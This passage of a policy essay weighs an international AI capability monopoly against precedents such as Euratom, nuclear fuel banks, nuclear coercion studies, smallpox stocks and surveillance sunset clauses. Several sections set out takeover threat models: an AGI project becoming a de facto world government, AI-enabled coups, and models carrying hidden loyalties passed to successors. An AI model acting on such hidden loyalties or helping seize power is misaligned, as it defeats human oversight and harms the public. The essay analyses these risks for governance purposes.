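Even the diversification policy has been lenient. In 2024, 30 years after the Lippe-Ems decision, more than 40% of the EU's uranium still came from former Soviet states, mainly Kazakhstan and Russia. Russia alone supplied 15.98% in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. S&P Global reported that Russian enrichment for EU customers rose that year from 2.45 million to 2.735 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. The Agency could have refused many of these contracts, but power stations designed around Russian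 fuel could not switch quickly, and a refusal might have left them without fuel.

The Agency's mandate has expanded only a little in nearly seventy years. It now monitors the market as a whole and follows the supply of radioactive isotopes for medicine, though it has no exclusive rights over those isotopes. It never took over the reactors or the rest of the electricity industry. This is evidence against the view that a limited monopoly must spread. The mandate probably stayed narrow because laboratories can establish whether uranium is enriched, which leaves officials little room to argue about what the Community owns, and because users can appeal and the Agency earns nothing by expanding its role. An AI treaty could copy the appeals and the fixed budget, but no laboratory test can decide whether a programming assistant counts as an automated AI researcher.

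### How Britain left

Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU and Euratom. It left in January 2020, but the Euratom rules continued to apply until the end of that year. The withdrawal agreement then ended Euratom's ownership of the special fissile material in Britain and passed title to whoever already had the right to use it. This transferred ownership of well over 100 tonnes of separated British plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, without anyone having to move it.

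Companies in the remaining member states kept their rights over material they had stored in Britain. The Commission also kept some powers over that material, including the right to require its owners to deposit it in a store the Commission could supervise. Otherwise, companies could have used material in Britain to bypass the common supply policy.

When Britain left Euratom, transferring legal title to nuclear material was easier than replacing Euratom's inspectors and its agreements with foreign suppliers. Before leaving, Britain had to set up its own safeguards system, agree on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and sign new nuclear agreements with the US, Canada and Australia. It had nearly four years to do this, and it already had an enrichment plant at Capenhurst and a long-established nuclear regulator. A member without these would have had the same legal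 right to leave but far more trouble keeping its reactors running.

### The problem that fuel banks address

A country with power reactors needs enriched uranium, and it may worry that foreign suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. The US, once the main supplier to Western countries, stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974. A country can protect itself by building its own enrichment plant, but enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb.

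A count of atoms shows why. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going. Remove 845 of the others, and 7 in 155 are uranium-235, or 4.5%, which suits most power reactors. Remove another 147, and the proportion is 7 in 8, close to weapons grade. By this rough measure, 85% of the removals come before the uranium is even good enough for a power station. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way.)

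A fuel bank is meant to make it unnecessary for countries to build their own enrichment plants, by supplying enriched uranium to any eligible country that loses its supplier. The IAEA runs one such reserve and has approved another in Russia, and the US keeps a third.

| | IAEA bank | Russian reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Oskemen, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Siberia |
| Size | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | About 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium |
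| In operation since | 2019 | 2011 |
| Owner | The IAEA | Russia, until a release |
| Funding | About $150 million in donations | Russia |
| Who decides on a release | The head of the IAEA | The head of the IAEA, whose request Russia has promised to fulfil |
| Known withdrawals | None | None |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered the first $50 million for the Kazakh bank on condition that governments gave twice as much. The US gave nearly $50 million and the EU up to €25 million. The United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan also contributed. The total was meant to fund the bank for about twenty years.

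A country can buy from the bank only if it has lost the fuel supply for a power station in exceptional circumstances and cannot replace it from any other source. According to the IAEA, the country must also have an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection, and the agency's board must not be considering any problem with those inspections. The country pays the market price. The Russian reserve has similar conditions and is open only to countries without nuclear weapons.

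These conditions leave the bank little room to favour some countries over others, which is probably their best feature. They also exclude the countries that worry others most. A government under investigation for hiding nuclear work can't use the bank, so the bank's promise of fuel can't dissuade that government from building its own plant.

### Why some countries objected

Several developing countries suspected that the banks were a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any country that didn't already have a working plant. Countries that had or planned their own plants, such as Brazil, Argentina and South Africa,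 could see that a bank introduced as an extra guarantee might later be used to argue that nobody else needed a plant.

The IAEA's board voted on the Russian reserve in November 2009, with 23 countries in favour, 8 against and 3 abstaining. A year later it voted on the Kazakh bank, with 28 in favour, none against and 6 abstaining. Neither plan required members to give up enrichment to be eligible. But the IAEA would own the material in the Kazakh bank, unlike the material in the Russian reserve, and this may explain some of the difference in support.

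A plant official told The Astana Times that nobody had requested the Kazakh uranium since the bank opened (*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*), and no request has become public since. Supporters can reply that insurance is useful even if nobody makes a claim. But no country is known to have abandoned an enrichment plant because of the banks, and Iran continued to expand its programme after both had opened. The banks may have been a modest success or an expensive project that made no difference, and the evidence fits both possibilities about equally well.

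The banks are also small. The 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan contain about 61 tonnes of uranium (the rest is fluorine), while EU power companies loaded 1,761 tonnes into their reactors in 2024. For the EU, the bank would last

61 ÷ 1,761 × 365 ≈ 13 days.

It could help one country with a few reactors for much longer. European companies protect themselves mainly with their own stocks, which at the end of 2024 could refuel their reactors more than three times on average.

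A reactor also can't burn the uranium the bank supplies until it has been made into fuel assemblies that fit the reactor exactly, which few companies can do. For Russian-designed reactors in the EU, this was the harder dependence to escape. It took until the end of 2025 for all their operators to sign contracts with non-Russian suppliers. The bank also depends on transit routes, since Kazakhstan is landlocked and the IAEA needed an agreement with Russia to move the uranium.

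Kazakhstan's reputation as a trusted host may prove more valuable than the fuel bank. In May 2026, the country signalled that it would take Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

### Weights are not uranium

Euratom's split between ownership and use works because inspectors can compare an operator's records with what is in the building. In 2024 safeguards covered 99.94% of the more than 539,000 tonnes of civil nuclear material in the EU. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the store a kilogram short, but somebody can copy a model's weights without making any inventory wrong, because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

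An international body could still hold legal title to a model's weights and license companies to run them. Legal title would help against a company that wanted to stay in business and obey the courts, but would do little against a thief or a government that had decided to leave the treaty. When Britain left Euratom, it kept its plutonium, but inspectors knew how much there was and could go on counting it. A country that left an AI treaty with one copy of a model could make many more, so an earlier count would not show how many it had.

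Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because inspectors can count them. But Euratom can own enriched uranium without owning natural uranium, whereas the same chip can run a pathogen model or a translation service. An AI version of Euratom that owned the chips would therefore have a much wider mandate than one limited to four capabilities.

### What would an AI fuel bank supply?

The nuclear fuel banks supply enriched uranium but not the plants that enrich it. An AI bank that handed out model weights would give countries the equivalent of an enrichment plant, and they would never need the bank again. The bank would therefore have to keep the model and supply its results, or let countries use it under supervision on the bank's own machines.

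For hacking, the bank could search a country's hospital and power-grid software for flaws and return the repairs. These results would be somewhat dangerous themselves, much as reactor fuel is most of the way to bomb material. Many countries run the same software, so a government that learned of a flaw in its own hospitals would learn how to attack hospitals elsewhere. The bank could reduce this risk by telling the software's maker first and releasing the details only after a repair was available.

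In biology, a bank could supply vaccine designs and diagnostic tests without the model that produced them. For code-breaking, the useful result is often just a warning that an encryption scheme is no longer safe. Even a warning reveals some information, as the speculation about elliptic curves after the NSA's announcement showed. Automated AI research suits this approach least, because its main product is better AI. A bank could supply a finished medical model, but that would not reassure a country that wanted the research in order to keep up with its rivals.

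An AI bank would also need constant restocking. The IAEA filled its fuel bank in 2019, and the uranium is still usable. A leading language model stored that year would be GPT-2, which couldn't help a hospital defend itself against the hacking models of 2026. The bank would need access to each new generation of the monopolist's models, so it would depend on the goodwill of the supplier it was meant to insure against. A country that wanted real insurance would have to ask for things that stay useful after a cutoff, such as repaired software, stockpiled vaccines and staff who can work without the model.

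## Does sole control of a dangerous capability give general coercive power?

A country with no other supplier might have to obey the sole holder of a dangerous capability on matters that have nothing to do with AI. People have long disagreed about how far this kind of power extends for nuclear weapons. On one view, the weapons give their owner influence on every issue, because rivals must take them into account even if nobody makes a threat. Henry Kissinger, later the US secretary of state, wrote in 1956 that every calculation of risk would have to include the Soviet nuclear stockpile. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) quote him in *Standoffs* and disagree. They think a weapon does little to compel obedience if it is too terrible to use or useless for the task at hand. If Kissinger's view holds for AI, a mandate over four capabilities would in practice give its holder power over much more than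 those four.

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence, since states that had them have often confronted states that didn't. From 1945 to 1949 the US was the only country with the bomb, yet the Soviet Union still tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

### How often nuclear-armed states get their way

Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In a compellent threat, one state demands that another change what it is doing and threatens force if it refuses, whereas a deterrent threat only warns the other side not to start something. Because some threats came from several states at once, there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

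| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed challengers against all others | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target against all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear-armed challengers against all others, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

The study doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because the gap between 29% and 41% could easily be chance. But it makes a large general advantage unlikely. If the threats were independent of each other, the 95% interval for the difference in the first row would be

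0.20 − 0.32 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 49 + 0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 193) = −0.12 ± 0.13,

so nuclear-armed states did somewhere between 25 points worse and 1 point better than the rest.

In many of the failures, the target could easily have met the demand. The US could not make North Korea return a captured spy ship in 1968, or make Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for such failures. A nuclear bomb can't free hostages or capture a city intact. Using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And the state making the threat usually has less at stake than a state defending its own survival, so it is hard to believe that the threatening state would accept those consequences.

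Matthew Kroenig (2013), whose own research reached the opposite conclusion, thinks something is wrong with these data. He points out that in some versions of the analysis, states with weaker conventional forces also made more successful threats, which he finds absurd. The data could still be sound if weak states threaten only when they expect to win, while strong states take on harder cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of selection. Demands over territory or leadership were less common among nuclear-armed challengers than among others (51% against 72%), and a model that estimated both who makes threats and who succeeds gave much the same result.

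There are only ten nuclear successes, and Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, notes that three are the same event, a joint demand by the US, Britain and France that Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo. However, joint failures also appear several times, and the findings barely change when each threat has only one challenger. A more serious problem is that few of the 49 threats were really nuclear. Reiter, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, counts only 19 overt nuclear threats in the whole record and suspects that coercion might work when the stakes are highest.

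### Winning without obedience

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He argues that the side with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can take more risks, and the other side backs down. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the superior side was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

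The evidence behind this is thin. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from either side. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that an error in Kroenig's 2013 data had sorted them into 17 groups instead of 26, which made the result look more certain than it was. When they corrected the error and used a method better suited to small samples, the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance rose from 0.3% to 7.2%. Some evidence for Kroenig remains, but it depends on disputed judgements, such as whether India or Pakistan had more warheads in 1999. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

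Kroenig's main analysis covers crises in which neither side has a monopoly. An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal covered monopolies and found that they helped states prevail. But crisis data count both obedience to a threat and victory by force as success. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq ignored the threat and the US and its allies had to fight. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure. Both choices are reasonable, but the first measures whether a state got what it wanted and the second measures whether its threat worked. The difference matters for AI because the holder of a monopoly may be strong enough to take what it wants without anyone obeying.

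Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have overlooked how states get into crises. A state that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can give way early. States that stay in a crisis despite this knowledge are determined, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win. This reasoning doesn't apply to a surprise threat, because the target could not take it into account beforehand. Their 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, finds that states have made only ten real nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which 30% succeeded. The clearest surprise was the American threat to Japan in 1945, though historians still disagree about how much the bomb and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed to the surrender.

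A body that develops dangerous AI in secret could repeatedly produce surprises of this kind. The low success rate of coercion with known nuclear arsenals may therefore understate what an AI monopolist could achieve.

### The four capabilities as threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons suggest that a threat would be more usable if carrying it out had few bad consequences for the holder. That is easier if the holder can act secretly, deniably, and repeatedly on a small scale. The target has to know who is making the demand, but if nobody else can be sure, the holder avoids most of the backlash that would follow a nuclear strike.

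| Capability | Secretly | In small doses | Repeatedly | Deniably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new flaws | Often |
| Pathogen design | Until people fall ill | Only if the disease isn't contagious | With difficulty | Possibly |
| Code-breaking | Yes | Yes | Until the target changes its encryption | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes, in the holder's own data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes, as ordinary research |

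Hacking comes closest to a practical instrument of coercion. It can shut down one hospital's computers or a whole power grid, and the attacker can stop when the target gives in. But it is hard to prove that a threat to hack is real without revealing the flaw it depends on, which the target can then repair. An attacker who knows of only one flaw therefore has little to bargain with, while a monopolist whose model finds new ones every week can easily give one up as a demonstration.

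Small attacks may also do too little damage to change a government's policy. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it, and Ukraine's policy towards Russia didn't soften. A sole holder could do far more damage, but the larger the attack, the more it would resemble an act of war and the harder it would be to deny.

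As a tool of coercion, a contagious pathogen has most of the drawbacks of a nuclear weapon and some additional ones. If ten people catch a disease and each case leads to three more, the tenth round of infection alone reaches 10 × 3¹⁰, or about 590,000 people, some of them probably in the holder's own country. Vaccinating that country first would make the threat more believable but would be difficult to hide. Agents that don't spread from person to person are easier to control. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI took nearly seven years to identify the man it held responsible. Such agents might help to frighten or kill particular people, but they are unlikely to make a large state give up something it values.

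Code-breaking is the most secret of the four and the least suitable for open threats, since a target that learns of it will change its codes. Its value lies in negotiation. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American code-breakers read the Japanese delegation's instructions and learned that Japan, which was asking for seven tons of battleship for every ten American tons, would settle for six. The US held out for six and got it. A holder that could read every government's messages would have a similar advantage in trade talks, alliances and elections, and the others might never know that they had conceded anything.

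Even the three more specific capabilities give different kinds of power. Exclusive control of pathogen design would probably give the holder the least power to make people obey day to day. Hacking and code-breaking would give more because the holder could use them without causing a catastrophe.

### Automated AI research as general power

Automated AI research is a threat mainly because it can produce other things, including better models for hacking, code-breaking and pathogen design. The holder of a mandate that covered only AI research could therefore still develop those three capabilities, whoever was supposed to control them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen model could keep improving itself in the thief's hands.

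The holder's lead could also grow quickly. Suppose it starts six months ahead of everyone else, and its automated researchers make as much progress in a year as its rivals would make in five. After that year, its lead is

0.5 + 5 − 1 = 4.5 years.

At the end of 2026, someone four and a half years behind would be using the models of mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. If the automated researchers were only 1.5 times as fast as the rivals, the lead would grow to one year. These figures are invented, but they show how much the lead depends on the strength of the feedback, and MacAskill has become less certain about how strong it is.

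Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen if AGI soon leads to superintelligence. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. With superintelligence, that board could command automated factories and armies, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one, and it alone would decide whether to share its power.

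This argument holds only if developers can make AGI obey them and progress is fast, lasts a long time and depends little on suppliers outside the project. Forethought calls the details speculative and accepts that bottlenecks might let competitors catch up. Factories and armies probably take longer to build than software, which would give other states time to react. Still, if these conditions held, the failure of nuclear threats would be weak evidence that AI coercion would fail too. Nuclear threats fail partly because a bomb can't seize territory or run a country, and a superintelligence with enough machines might do both.

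The holder's own citizens could be the first to lose their power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could do their work instead. The paper warns of AI workforces that obey one leader, loyalties that developers hide inside a model, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A monopoly on AI research would create the last of these by design. It would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, since a disloyal model could pass them on to its successors. The paper recommends sharing access among several independent parties. A sole holder could do this inside its own organisation, but might have little desire to.

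These dangers exist even if the holder's threats would fail. They are the main reason a mandate over AI research has much broader effects than one over pathogen design, even if a treaty could state each in one line.

### Leverage by refusal

The holder can also pressure others by withholding something they need. If only one body can find the worst flaws in hospital software, it can delay the repairs until a government changes its vote on something else. It can similarly withhold a vaccine, a warning about broken encryption, or permission to release a model.

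Withholding help is a far more usable threat than attacking. The holder can delay help by a week or a year, repeat the delay, and blame a security review. If a month without repairs would cost a country $2 billion in expected damage, the country would be better off accepting any demand that cost it less than that, while the holder might lose almost nothing by delaying. Other countries would also find it harder to punish the holder for being slow than for shutting down a power grid.

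Requiring approval gives a government similar leverage over companies. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions that have little to do with safety. China began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for generative AI in 2023. Officials later withheld approval until models conformed to the government's "core socialist values". This shows that a registration rule can turn into political control, though that was a smaller step in China than it would be in a democracy because the government already controlled what people could publish.

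The American case is less clear. After officials forced Fable off the market in June 2026, Anthropic tightened its classifier and promised to give the government more early access to some future models. Both concessions concerned security, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded anything unrelated to it. But companies that need the same officials' goodwill for their next release may make concessions on other matters without being asked, and there would be little evidence if they did.

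MacAskill's plan openly uses refusal as a penalty: countries that lose their good standing would be shut out of AI-related trade. He intends this to enforce safety standards, but members could use the same penalty to enforce any other demand if enough of them wanted to.

Refusing to supply a capability gives leverage only over those who have no good alternative. When Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, European governments found other suppliers and continued to support Ukraine. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from over 40% in 2021 to less than 20% in 2024. A monopolist's customers couldn't switch until somebody else developed the capability. For the ability to find software flaws, that might take only months, so the holder would have to use its leverage sparingly or it would encourage others to develop the capability sooner. A sole holder of automated AI research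 would have less to fear from competitors, since its customers would fall further behind while they looked for an alternative.

### Which checks remove which leverage

MacAskill's safeguards are meant mainly to protect the founders from the US. Splitting the encrypted weights would make it harder for one member to run a model alone and use it to threaten the rest. It would not protect countries outside the project if the founders agreed to threaten them together. If six of the nine founders must agree to decrypt a model, splitting the weights would also give any four the power to withhold it. Kill switches go further, because a single founder could stop the project's computers and demand concessions before letting them run again.

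A ban on own use would forbid the holder to attack or spy, but still let it find flaws and help others repair them. This would remove the threat of attack as long as outsiders could check that the holder complied. Inspectors could examine a record of everything anyone asked the model to do, provided that nobody ran a second copy elsewhere. They could not rely on victims to report violations, because people whose messages the holder had decrypted would not notice. The ban also would not stop the holder from refusing or delaying help with repairs, because withholding help isn't a use of the capability. Only a duty to supply would address that directly.

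If a monopoly covered automated AI research, a ban on the holder using the capability would have to cover both the research and the models it produces. A body that only guarded the capability could accept such a ban, but a project meant to build superintelligence could not. Giving the project's members separate keys would only determine which of them shared in its lead.

Countries outside the project might still restrain it. Forethought suggests that they could threaten war, or withhold the parts needed to make chips, until the project shared its model weights. It adds that this is less likely to work against a coalition, which would have stronger armed forces and might include the entire chip supply chain. Adding countries to the project to restrain the US therefore makes it harder for outsiders to restrain the project. A chip embargo would also take effect slowly, because chips already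 in data centres would keep working. It might stop a project whose lead grew by a few months each year, but it would probably come too late against one whose lead grew by four years in a single year.

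## Do expiry dates, outside review and exit rights hold?

Most plans to restrain a sole holder rely on an expiry date, outside reviewers or the members' right to leave. Governments have tried all three on other powers. One of the longest trials concerns the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories.

### The smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Dozens of laboratories had kept samples of variola, the virus that causes it, but by 1984 all except two had destroyed them or handed them over. WHO now lists two authorised collections, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. This is close to a narrow monopoly, though it has two holders, and other laboratories remain free to study other viruses.

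WHO expected the two holders to destroy their stocks as well, and set a series of dates.

| Date set in | Destruction due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | End of 1993 | Scientists asked for more time to study the virus |
| 1994 | June 1995 | WHO's executive board put off the decision |
| 1996 | June 1999 | Member states allowed research to continue until 2002 at the latest |
| 1999 | 2002 | Member states extended the research and set no new date |

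The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, considered whether to destroy the smallpox virus in 2011, 2014 and 2019, and postponed the decision each time. The People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health campaigners, was still calling for destruction before the 2024 assembly. That year, the US National Academies left the choice between keeping and destroying the virus outside the scope of their study of smallpox readiness.

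The reasons for waiting changed. At first, scientists wanted to sequence the virus. By 1999 American officials feared that other countries had kept secret stocks, and they wanted live virus for testing drugs and vaccines. US regulators approved the first drug in 2018 and a second in 2021. By 2019 laboratories could make the virus from public information with common procedures, as WHO told that year's assembly. Gareth Williams, a doctor quoted in The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, thinks this makes the stocks redundant, because researchers can already make the parts they need. Supporters of keeping the stocks argue that if a terrorist could rebuild the virus, defenders should go on preparing for it.

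The delay allowed research that helped produce treatments, and countries later used smallpox drugs and vaccines against mpox, a related disease. But the deadlines failed, mainly because only the US and Russia could destroy the virus. When the assembly couldn't agree, both countries kept it.

An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem. The holder's exclusive right ends without any action from the holder if other countries stop enforcing the ban on everybody else. Deleting the holder's models, like destroying the smallpox stocks, requires the holder to act, so a treaty that required deletion would need some way to make the holder comply.

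### Surveillance powers with an end date

Under a sunset clause in American law, a power ends if Congress does nothing. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, let the FBI demand business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism investigations. It was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it in time for eight of its ten deadlines, renewed it about a day late in June 2015, and let it lapse in March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on a bill and President Trump threatened a veto. By then, a power meant to last four years had lasted more than eighteen. Investigators could still use it in cases that had begun before the final deadline.

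Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a much larger power. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target, and they had about 350,000 targets in 2025. In 2008 Congress gave it an expiry date, and it has set a new one at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

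FISA Section 702 was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) reports that some members of both parties held out for a ten-day extension instead of a full renewal because they wanted the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. Congress then moved the date to 12 June. Before that date, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026), Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was due to become acting director of national intelligence, and Trump tied his own support to an election bill. So the law lapsed partly for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

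The surveillance continued after the law expired, because a court had approved a year of collection in March and the law keeps such approvals in force until they run out. The Brennan Center estimates that this one will run out in March 2027, about nine months after the law expired. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on this material, according to Michigan Public (2026), so it has a strong reason to look for another route. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that two senior senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. By mid-November Congress hadn't decided whether to revive the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

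Sunset provisions rarely end a power elsewhere either. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000. From the 1970s most American states adopted sunset reviews, which often covered the boards that license occupations. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation.

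But a deadline also gives critics a regular chance to bargain. Most changes to Section 702 came with a renewal. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' data into law, and the number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. (The FBI had already begun to tighten its own rules, so the law can't take all the credit.)

An AI mandate should expire unless members vote to renew it. Approvals issued under it should expire on the same day. Otherwise, a project could give itself five years of training permits just before the mandate expired and carry on as before.

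### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

Intelsat, the satellite network on which MacAskill modelled his draft treaty, kept closer to its timetable. Eleven countries signed its interim agreements in August 1964. The American company Comsat held 61% of the shares and ran the system. The members were supposed to agree on permanent terms by 1970, but the talks continued until 1971 and the new terms took effect in 1973. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so the Americans lost nothing from the delay.

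They eventually gave up a good deal. The permanent agreement limited any one member to 40% of the votes and moved the management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff. It also required members to consult Intelsat before backing a rival international system that might cause it serious economic harm. This protection weakened in the 1980s. President Reagan approved competing satellites in 1984. In 1988 a private rival, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic telephone cable opened. In 2000 the US Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in America unless it became a private company, which it did in July 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to ensure that poorer countries kept their connections.

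The members had leverage that the junior founders of an AI project would lack. A satellite link needs a station at each end, so the US needed foreign ground stations and telephone traffic. Some European countries were also building their own satellites. Once the members had alternatives, there was no safety reason to keep the monopoly, because a second satellite company posed no risk of mass harm. An AI project could run its models without any member's cooperation, and it could always argue that releasing the capability was still too dangerous.

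### What reviewers can stop

Someone independent would have to test that argument. Existing reviewers of dangerous or secret work differ in how much they can learn, what they can stop and who can dismiss them.

| Reviewer | Access to secret material | Power to stop the work | Who can dismiss its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's smallpox committee | Research proposals and inspection results | Can withhold approval, but can't force a government to obey | WHO |
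| US surveillance court | Whatever the government submits | Yes | Congress, by impeachment |
| US privacy board | Yes | None | The president |

The smallpox committee has met since 1999 and oversees all research on the live virus and the safety inspections of both laboratories, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A subcommittee approves each project. The committee seems to have kept the work within bounds, since every live-virus project it approved for 2013–14 extended an earlier one. But it has also pressed for wider limits. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that it wanted to let researchers insert a marker gene into the virus, and to let laboratories around the world handle fragments of up to 20% of its genome. In 2005 governments at the World Health Assembly reacted with grave concern to American plans to engineer the virus, according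 to Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication*. Scientists who know a field well enough to review it probably tend to want more research in it, while most of the governments in the assembly had no smallpox programme to protect.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of federal judges with security clearances, has real power. It must approve the rules for Section 702 each year and can order the government to correct them. In 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that part of the NSA's collection was unconstitutional because it swept in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and the agency changed its methods. Bates also complained that the government had admitted to seriously misdescribing a major programme for the third time in less than three years. The court's power therefore depended on the agency describing its own work honestly.

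The same court had also let a limited power grow. Section 215 covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and in 2006 the court secretly accepted that this could include the telephone records of nearly everyone in the country. It renewed the programme every few months until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. The court usually hears only from the government, and a judge who hears both sides may decide differently. In a criminal case where the defendant had a lawyer, an ordinary federal court became the first to hold that certain searches of Americans' messages under Section 702 need a warrant, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains.

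The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine secret counterterrorism programmes but can only give advice. In January 2014 it reported that the telephone programme had no proper basis in Section 215 and had made no concrete difference to any terrorism case it could find. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, when Section 215's expiry date forced a vote. The board's advice can evidently have an effect when a deadline makes somebody act on it.

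The board itself was easier to stop. In January 2025 the administration fired two members without stating a cause, which left one member and no quorum, according to midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). The two sued, and the appeals court put their case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes that ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. In November 2026, James was still urging the court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

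An American panel set up to review an AI monopoly would have the same weakness if its members were ordinary appointees. Judges would be safer if they had their own technical staff and a lawyer with security clearance to argue against the monopoly's holder. The countries that don't run an international project could appoint its reviewers. Those reviewers would still need a way to halt the computers, because no court officer could enforce their decision against the US.

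### Leaving with the capability or without it

When reviewers fail, members may want to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that people in a worsening organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The threat to leave makes managers listen, but if leaving is too easy, the people who would have complained most effectively go first. Hirschman's example is the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The most demanding customers switched to trucks, the government covered the railway's losses, and its managers no longer heard from anyone who could press effectively for improvement. He noted that a monopolist may even welcome its critics' departure, as some Latin American governments did when they encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

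Members with their own chips and researchers would be best able to leave an AI project, and also best able to tell whether it was being careful. If they left, the remaining members would have less influence.

Leaving is more dangerous when the departing member keeps the capability. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must explain itself to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their consent. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It had already expelled the inspectors watching some 8,000 used fuel rods. It extracted plutonium from the rods, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

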